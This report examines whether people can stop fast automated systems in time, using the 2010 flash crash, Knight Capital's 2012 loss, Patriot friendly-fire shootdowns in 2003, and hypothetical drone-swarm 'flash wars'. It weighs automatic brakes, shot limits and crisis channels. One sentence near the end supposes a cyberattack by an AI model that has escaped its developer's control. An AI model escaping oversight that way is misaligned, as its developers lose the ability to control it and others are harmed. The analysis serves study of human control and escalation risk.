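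Governments have done little to settle these questions. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice. A broader American initiative, the Political Declaration on military AI, no longer helps. An early draft in 2023 mentioned human control of nuclear weapons, but Kimball notes that the published version leaves it out. (The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* still credits the declaration with that recommendation, apparently following the draft.)

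Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. He would keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from the launch system, and would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans. The disconnection is sensible and has fairly few drawbacks, because a president can receive a warning without the warning computer being linked to the missiles. The ban on choosing targets would sacrifice more, since it would rule out the possible benefits of faster planning along with the dangers. Because governments cannot inspect each other's command software, they would struggle to verify either rule, just as they would struggle to verify a threat to remove people from the decision.

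In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations, as Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) also calls on governments to lengthen decision times and move away from launch on warning. These changes would do more for human control than most of the wording in the table. A president who has a day to decide, instead of seven minutes, has time to ask where an assessment came from and request other options.

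## Trading algorithms: the flash crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

Financial markets are the best-documented case of rival automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Exchanges record the time of every order, regulators can demand the records, and the people who lost money are still around to answer questions. Traders have also given their machines the authority that governments promise to keep from theirs. A trading program decides for itself what to buy and sell, and a person steps in only if something seems wrong. (This is a human on the loop, where the machine acts unless somebody stops it.)

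Much algorithmic trading is high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within thousandths or millionths of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that it makes up about 55 per cent of American share trading.

### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the "flash crash" together. Their staff published the main account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

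The day of the flash crash was already a bad one for markets because investors were worried about Greek debt. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30 p.m. in New York.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary and some press coverage, identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and sold the contracts in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, it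 needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts.

Volume was a poor guide because it counts how often contracts change hands, not how many buyers want to keep them. As a simplified model, suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times within a minute. The program responds by selling another 0.09*k* contracts, so its selling speeds up by itself once *k* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. High-frequency traders try never to hold much for long, so they can easily pass a contract around that often.

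At first these traders absorbed some of the selling and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all, and the price fell by 3 per cent. Then they began trading mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

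At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer stopped all trading in E-minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains this safeguard, called Stop Logic. Many investors leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the computer calculates that a chain of these sales would move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, it stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction.

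When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 more than twice as fast, in about six minutes after the pause, while the price was rising.

The pause probably helped, but one case can't prove it. Stop Logic operates only after an unusually sharp fall, so it tends to start near the bottom, and buyers might have come back anyway. The stock market, which had no common pause, provides better evidence. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their programs to halt after a large price movement so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but when many halted at about 2.45, some shares had hardly any buyers left. Staff wondered whether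 the prices were errors or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Those who went back to trading by hand could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume.

Some orders then matched "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post because they must quote something and do not expect anyone to accept. Shares sold for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, the consulting firm, but orders went to other exchanges. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover.

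After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent away from the price at 2.40. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds. Trades below the 60 per cent threshold stood, so someone who had sold at a 55 per cent loss had to bear it.

### The dispute about the causes

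The regulators' staff gave the fund's large sale a leading role in the 2010 crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* objects that this blames a slow trader for a structural weakness in fast markets, and cites research by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded the E-mini that week. They found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before. This clears them of panicking, but it also means they did not act as a brake. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the fund was selling 75,000. (The official report drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent.)

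Menkveld (2017) emphasises the links between markets. When a large seller drives down the price in one market, arbitrageurs usually buy there and quickly resell elsewhere, which connects the seller with buyers in other markets. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price can collapse. According to an INSEAD Knowledge report on the same line of research, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

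In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow, of contributing to the crash. *U.S. v. Sarao*, a comment in a Georgetown law review, describes 22 criminal counts, including spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Fortune (2016) reported on a study, co-written by former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, that found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not show that he caused the crash.

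The fund's sale alone does not explain the fall either. It made up less than half of the net selling by longer-term investors before the pause, and the market absorbed faster selling from the same program a few minutes later. A more plausible explanation is that the fund made a large sale into a market that had already lost most of its buyers. The Chicago exchange could stop the fall without knowing its cause because Stop Logic responds only to prices.

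### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

When Knight Capital's trading system failed in 2012, its staff tried to find the cause first. Knight, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The main source on the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that the firm accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

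Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the exchanges. The software still contained an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, an old routine that Knight meant to delete at the same time. But a technician copying the code to eight servers missed one, and nobody checked his work.

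At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff automatic e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked properly and the eighth started Power Peg. Without its counter, the routine kept sending orders to the market after Knight's customers had received their shares. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used partly for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and its information was delayed when trading was heavy. Since the account held trades from several sources, staff could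 not quickly tell which source was producing the new ones.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began making the same error as the eighth. If customers' orders were spread evenly across the servers, the error spread from one in eight orders to all of them.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop sending orders. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. The loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear the rest of the loss. It merged with a competitor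 the following year.

### How much time was there?

People can stop a process only if their stopping time is shorter than *T*, the time left before the point of no return.

*T* was extremely short at the end of the flash crash. CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), testified to the Senate that the E-mini's final drop was 12.75 points in about half a second. The last six points took about five thousandths of a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, and much longer to make sense of a falling price, so only an automatic brake could have worked.

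The fund could have cancelled its program between 2.32 and 2.45, and 13 minutes is plenty of time for somebody who is watching the price. The crash became too fast for people only near the end. For the most extreme trades in individual shares, *T* was several hours, because the exchanges could still undo them that evening.

Knight's *T* depends on how much money it could afford to lose. If the $460 million loss built up evenly, Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. If we assume, for illustration, that it could survive losing at most $100 million, it had about ten minutes. Disconnecting the router from the market should not have taken that long, and senior staff noticed the strange position at the open. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the fault while the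 router kept trading. They may also have been reluctant to cut off customers, since the router carried at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares.

Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to the router, trading would have stopped automatically within about a second. Even without that, people at Knight could have prevented the losses, because they had almost an hour and a half between the first e-mail and the opening of the market.

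### The brakes that followed

American exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole market after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. On 6 May the Dow fell little more than 9 per cent at its lowest, so the rules did not halt trading. Regulators later lowered the threshold and switched to the broader S&P 500. Since 2013 a 7 per cent fall from the previous day's close has stopped trading across the market for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

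The exchanges also introduced price bands for single stocks. During most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies, and for large ones they double in the last 25 minutes of the day. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that stock for at least five minutes. During a pause, orders can no longer move to another exchange, as they did with Accenture.

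In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach the market. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem but did not look much further. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

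The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015. After heavy falls in China, American shares dropped steeply at the open, though not by the 7 per cent needed to halt the whole market. The bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in more than 450 shares and funds. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. With some of the underlying shares paused or not yet open, traders could not tell what the baskets were worth, and the prices of several funds fell far below the value of their baskets. Trading in many stocks resumed and then paused again. The exchanges later changed how they restart trading.

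In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, falling share prices triggered the market-wide halt for the first time since the new thresholds took effect. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed in fairly good order. The fall never reached the 13 per cent threshold. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, argues that the market was resilient. It reports that the largest daily swing in the Dow was 1,904 points, compared with 1,010 in the flash crash. The Dow was about twice as high in 2020, so the two swings were similar in percentage terms. But average volatility over the month was about double that of the comparable period in 2010, and shares in large companies did not sell for a cent, as some had in the flash crash.

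On three of those four days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. This was not a failure of the halts, which give people time to reconsider but don't prevent them from selling afterwards. Investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less in a pandemic.

Halts can also make a fall worse if traders expect them. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. On 7 January shares fell 5 per cent and trading paused for 15 minutes. When it resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second threshold ended trading for the day. Like the generals of 1914, they expected to be worse off if they waited while others acted. The market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening, in its first week.

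### Why an exchange can stop

All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a single computer can stop everyone at once, and no trader has to worry that a competitor will carry on during the pause. This solves the problem that Moltke saw in halting an army beside another that was still mobilising. Share trading was spread over many exchanges in 2010, and only the later rules made them act together. Two armed rivals may have forces in the same stretch of sea, but those forces take orders from separate command systems, and neither government can pause both.

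The exchange is also a fairly neutral operator, and traders must accept its rules in advance to use it. It does have its own interests, and CME Group (2010) responded to the official report by urging regulators to require pauses like Stop Logic in other markets. But it did not need to persuade anyone before it stopped trading for five seconds on 6 May. The United Nations can call for a ceasefire and mediators can help arrange one, but neither can force two armies to pause, even that briefly.

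The exchanges were able to undo some of the worst damage hours later by cancelling trades. No one can undo the sinking of a ship in this way, though governments at war can apologise, pay compensation and return prisoners.

The harm in both cases was limited to money. Knight's shareholders lost heavily, but nobody died. This also makes it easier to build a sensitive brake for trading, because a needless pause does little harm. A needless pause in an air defence system might let a real missile through, so a commander would want much stronger evidence before allowing a pause.

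Another advantage of markets is that a collapse attracts people who can profit by ending it. When good shares become very cheap, somebody usually buys them, whereas an army that suddenly stops fighting may attract an attack.

Armed rivals can still copy some of the markets' safeguards. Each can put automatic limits on its own weapons without anyone's permission, as Knight should have done with its router. The two can also agree in advance on signals and rules for a joint pause. But each would have to pause its own systems and trust the other to do the same, which traders on the Chicago exchange did not have to do.

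## Autonomous weapons and the prospect of a flash war

Since 1984, the US Army has had a weapon that can fire without a human order. The weapon, Patriot, is a ground-based air defence system in which a radar tracks approaching objects, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire missiles at those classified as hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The inquiries that followed show who could have stopped each shot and how long they had to do so.

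### One minute over Kuwait

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot won't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, where a computer can mistake far more things for a missile.

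John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought its automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war and then, by Hawley's account, reduced its crews' training and experience.

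The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that by 2003 Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the invasion, crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The crews did have reason to hurry, because one type of Iraqi missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

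Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit instruments did not show it. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria for this classification were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

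They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

The crew therefore had time to stop. According to Paul Scharre's report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), they also had the authority, since the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot. But the Army had taught them not to doubt their system, whereas Stanislav Petrov doubted his satellites in 1983 partly because he knew the system was new. Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the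 crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

A day later, a friendly Patriot battery's automated system misidentified an American F-16, and its radar locked on to the plane. The frightened pilot took the battery for an enemy one, fired on it and destroyed the radar. Nobody died.

### The order to get ready

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. They ordered units to put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

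On 2 April electromagnetic interference, possibly from other radars, made a battery report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley explains that near the end of its flight the interceptor turned on its own seeker to search for the missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and it killed the pilot.

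Commanders had kept the launchers off ready status as a safeguard, but the computer was in automatic mode, so the order to ready the launchers also fired the weapon. The director seems to have expected a further step before firing, like the second order that bombers need under positive control. Keeping the launchers ready and switching the computer to semi-automatic would have provided that step, although a crew might then have been too slow against a real missile.

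He could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The crew had done what the Army had trained them to do, and Hawley doubted they knew for certain that they had shot at an aircraft.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, which stopped the shootdowns. But getting permission could easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting.

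Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. There were 41,000 sorties, so the two losses come to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a tiny error rate would therefore have produced some tragedies, and nuclear warning systems have the same difficulty.

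Scharre considers both losses normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but he thinks people limited the damage. Different crews tend to make different mistakes, and they can stop when something looks wrong. A thousand weapons running the same software might all make the same mistake, and keep making it until they ran out of ammunition. Hawley is less confident in the crews. He thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", and he reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests.

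### The flash-war argument

In 2003 the other side had no comparable automation. A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that automated forces on both sides start or widen faster than people can intervene. The term comes from the flash crash of 2010. Scharre's book *Army of None* devotes one of its parts to the idea. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) sets out the argument in the most detail.

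Altmann and Sauer start from the fact that nobody can test two rival systems together. An army can fly its drones against copies of themselves but not against the enemy's real software, which is secret. Their civilian example is a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the listing, worked out that one program set its price at 1.27 times its rival's, while the rival set its own at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a round.

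A similar model applies to weapons. Suppose state A's software responds to each attack with *a* times as much force, and state B's with *b* times as much. Each full round then multiplies the fighting by *a* × *b*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1.2, the product is 0.96 and the fighting dies out. If *b* is 1.3, the product is 1.04 and the fighting grows. Each state knows only its own multiplier, so neither can calculate the product, and A may start an escalation even though it programmed its weapons to respond with less force than was used against them.

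How quickly this becomes dangerous depends on how long each round lasts. If the fighting grows by 27 per cent a round, it grows a thousandfold in 29 rounds. That takes about a month if people respond once a day, and half a minute if machines respond once a second.

Governments may give machines this authority even if they would prefer not to. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. An article in Defense One (2015) likewise suggested that some governments might want autonomous weapons partly because they thought their rivals would get them. Work's remarks suggest an assurance game more than a prisoner's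 dilemma, because he wanted to keep people in charge unless a rival did otherwise.

Speed also removes the time that officers used to catch false alarms during the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer point out that remote control adds a delay of up to a few seconds, and human thought adds a few minutes. Drone swarms facing each other at close range might have to react within a fraction of a second to something that looks like an attack, such as sunlight resembling a rocket's flame.

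Michael Horowitz argues in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills" that a government has more reason to strike first if it expects to lose very quickly when attacked. Schelling had earlier raised the same worry about bombers on unprotected airfields. The government also has little idea how good the enemy's software is, because satellite images can show how many drones there are but not the code they run. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that a state's beliefs about what military AI can do will probably affect stability as much as the technology's actual capabilities.

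Altmann and Sauer add that swarms might make deliberate attacks more tempting, because they are cheap, hard to stop and put no soldiers at risk. That is a serious worry, but a government that launches a surprise attack has not lost control of its weapons.

The comparison with markets has limits. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders a second because nothing physical has to move. A missile flying at one kilometre per second needs 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres, and a ship that has fired all its missiles must return to port for more. A flash war therefore needs rival forces that are close together, well armed, and free to fire without permission. Commanders also have a strong reason not to field such forces, because a weapon that nobody can control may attack its owner. Altmann and Sauer accept that this risk encourages armies to keep people involved, but fear that competitive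 pressure will outweigh it.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose A and B each keep a swarm of armed drones over the same strait during a political crisis, with the swarms about five kilometres apart. The following sequence is hypothetical.

| Time | What happens | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | A allows its drones to fire in self-defence without approval, because jamming keeps cutting their radio link | Yes. A commander can keep the approval rule or move the swarm back |
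| 0 seconds | One of A's drones mistakes sunlight on the water for a rocket launch | No. Nobody knows about it yet |
| 1 second | A's drones scatter, and one fires at a drone belonging to B | Hardly. An operator would have to notice and cancel the shot within a second |
| 2 seconds | B's drones detect a real rocket and fire back | No |
| 30 seconds | Each side has lost a dozen drones. B's software finds the crewed ship that controls A's swarm and recommends attacking it | Yes, if the software needs approval to attack a crewed ship |
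| 3 minutes | An officer at B's shore battery approves the attack | Yes. He can refuse, or ask for more information |
| 3 to 5 minutes | An anti-ship missile flies towards the ship | Only if B can abort it |
| 30 minutes | Ministers in both capitals learn that the ship is on fire | Yes, but only over what to do next |

For the first half-minute, the exchange is too fast to stop. The radio link takes a few seconds and the operator needs a few minutes to think, so the operator cannot prevent something that takes one second.

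After that, people have time but poor information. The officer at the shore battery has an accurate report that A's drones fired first. The report leaves out the sunlight because only A's drone recorded it, and A's staff may take hours to find that record. He may approve the attack for reasons that would seem sensible to anyone in his position.

The best chances to prevent a war therefore come the day before, when a commander chooses the rules, and later, when the fighting is about to spread from drones to people. If B's battery also fires automatically, the second chance disappears. Altmann and Sauer's most alarming outcomes also depend on this. They fear swarms that can reach nuclear delivery systems or the antennas and sensors of nuclear command. Damage to these would frighten a government even if nobody died.

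### What players and presidents did

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, tested some of these ideas in a wargame. Players changed their forces' autonomy settings as the conflict went on, partly to show resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

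A player who gives his weapons more autonomy to show resolve is giving up control, as Kahn's driver did when he threw out his steering wheel. But an opponent who sees the same drones in the same place may well not notice the change.

However, this was one exploratory game, and RAND recommended playing more scenarios. No such war has happened, so game designers have to guess how the machines would behave, and their guess affects the result. A single game also makes it hard to tell whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, ran crisis simulations in early 2023 as a randomised trial, which addresses this last problem. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varying a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they kept combining diplomatic, economic and military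 pressure.

The two results are compatible because CSIS studied how people choose a strategy against a rival with AI, while RAND's players had machines that acted quickly on their behalf. AI may leave a government's aims largely unchanged and still start a fight the government did not want.

Other evidence suggests that such a fight might stay small. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The teams that lost a drone were less inclined to retaliate with force.

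Real governments have behaved similarly. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets but called off the attack, saying that it might have killed about 150 people and that this would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested but did not retaliate.

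Two cases prove little, and Trump may have had other reasons for caution. Drones also make incidents more common, because governments send them on riskier missions and opponents are more willing to shoot at them. Suppose crewed patrols lead to one shootdown a year, with a 10 per cent chance of serious fighting. If drone patrols lead to five shootdowns a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of serious fighting, the annual risk is about 9.6 per cent, which is almost the same.

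Also, in all these examples a person decided how to respond to the loss. The evidence is reassuring about the officer at the shore battery, who might decide that a dozen drones are not worth a ship, but it doesn't apply to software that returns fire two seconds after the first shot, unless its programmers designed it to treat drones and crews differently.

### Faster targeting in 2026

Scharre and Depp reported that the Pentagon used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Such software can search surveillance data for possible targets, rank them and suggest which weapon to use. It can make a campaign much faster, but a commander can still halt the strikes, so this is not yet automatic escalation.

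Faster targeting is dangerous even without a flash war, because it can leave people too little time to check each target. If 20 officers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets, they have 12,000 minutes between them. With 100 targets a day they can spend two hours on each, with 1,000 they have 12 minutes, and with 10,000 they have just over a minute, about what the Patriot crew had. At 10,000 a day there would still be a human in the loop, but he could do little more than accept the computer's answer, which would probably mean more dead civilians and wasted missiles.

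Targeting software could contribute to a flash war indirectly, by speeding up a military campaign. An enemy that expects to lose its missile launchers within hours may fire them early or let them fire automatically. It might react the same way to a fast campaign that used no AI.

Missile defence is closer to the flash-war scenario, since the weapon may have to fire before a person has time to think. But these systems mostly shoot at incoming threats, and they stay near the base or ship they protect. Two rival Patriot batteries could not escalate against each other unless one misidentified the other side's aircraft as missiles. Altmann and Sauer call such systems automatic and reserve "autonomous" for weapons that would roam in less predictable surroundings and choose among many kinds of target, though they admit that the boundary is blurred. A report from CNAS (2021), the think tank that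 published Scharre's study, states that the American military has already deployed weapons that operate autonomously through every step of an attack.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation. Hawley thought that a similar phrase, "positive human control", had made little difference to Patriot because developers considered it satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console.

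The directive is also only a policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, reports that the current secretary wants the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and argues that Congress should set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. ARI considers the spread of modern AI through military operations more urgent than the older question of fully autonomous weapons. That seems right for 2026, though a law on human involvement would need to specify how much time and information the human must have.

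### Brakes that an army can fit alone

The Pentagon's directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. These rules limit how much harm the weapon can do. For example, a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must finish within 30 minutes cannot attack anything more than 50 kilometres from its starting point.

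They would do little about the exchange over the strait, which takes half a minute and happens where the commander wanted his drones to be. A limit on shots would help more. If A's swarm could fire only four rockets before a person had to approve a fifth, B would still lose a few drones to the mistake, but A's machines could not keep the exchange going. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have worked the same way if it had been connected.

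However, an enemy who learns the limit can send four decoys first. A commander would want to keep the number secret and raise it when he expected an attack. But a false alarm is most dangerous in a crisis, so he would be relaxing the limit when he was most likely to need it.

Another option is to make drones fly home if they lose contact with their operators, as bombers do under positive control. Armies dislike this because an enemy could then send the drones home with a radio jammer, and resistance to jamming is one of the main attractions of autonomy. As a compromise, a drone that loses its link could keep flying and watching but not start an attack. This rule would be fairly easy to accept for patrol drones, whose owner can tolerate some losses, but it would suit a ship's missile defences badly, since the crew would die if the system didn't fire.

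### Brakes that need two sides

Altmann and Sauer want a treaty that bans weapons from making life-and-death decisions without human control. They recognise that inspectors could hardly verify compliance, because switching a drone to autonomous operation might take one click and no government will show a rival the code that runs its weapons. They therefore suggest putting a "glass box" in every relevant weapon to keep a secure record of its sensor data and its operator's commands. After a suspicious attack, the owner would have to hand the encrypted record to an international monitor.

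A glass box might discourage cheating, though it cannot stop a rocket. A government could also offer the record as evidence that it had fired by mistake. In the hypothetical clash, that would help only if A could find the relevant few seconds and send them to B before B's ministers decided how to respond.

Altmann and Sauer also consider a narrower agreement that would keep rival swarms apart and forbid targeting nuclear weapons. They think the military powers would refuse it because it would reduce their capability too much. They may be too pessimistic about the rule keeping swarms apart. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea, and neither had to give up any ships. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 rules. A rocket travelling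 at half a kilometre per second crosses five kilometres in 10 seconds but needs 200 seconds to cross 100 kilometres. Keeping swarms 100 kilometres apart instead of five would therefore give operators about three more minutes to look at what their drones had seen.

A telephone call is too slow to stop the first half-minute of the exchange, but it might prevent what comes later if the person at the other end believes what he hears. Scharre notes that Soviet officers could have called Washington during the false alarm of 1983, but an American denial would have been worthless, because an attacker would also have denied it. A mistake with drones is easier to prove, because A can order its swarm to turn back and B can watch it leave.

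A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November.

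A channel run by diplomats might handle some AI incidents quite well, such as a cyberattack by a model that has escaped its developer's control. For a clash between drones, the channel would need to connect the officers who control them, at any hour, and those officers would need the authority to order a pause themselves. If they have to ask their capitals first, the explanation about the sunlight will probably arrive after somebody has approved the attack on the ship.

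## Language models in simulated crises

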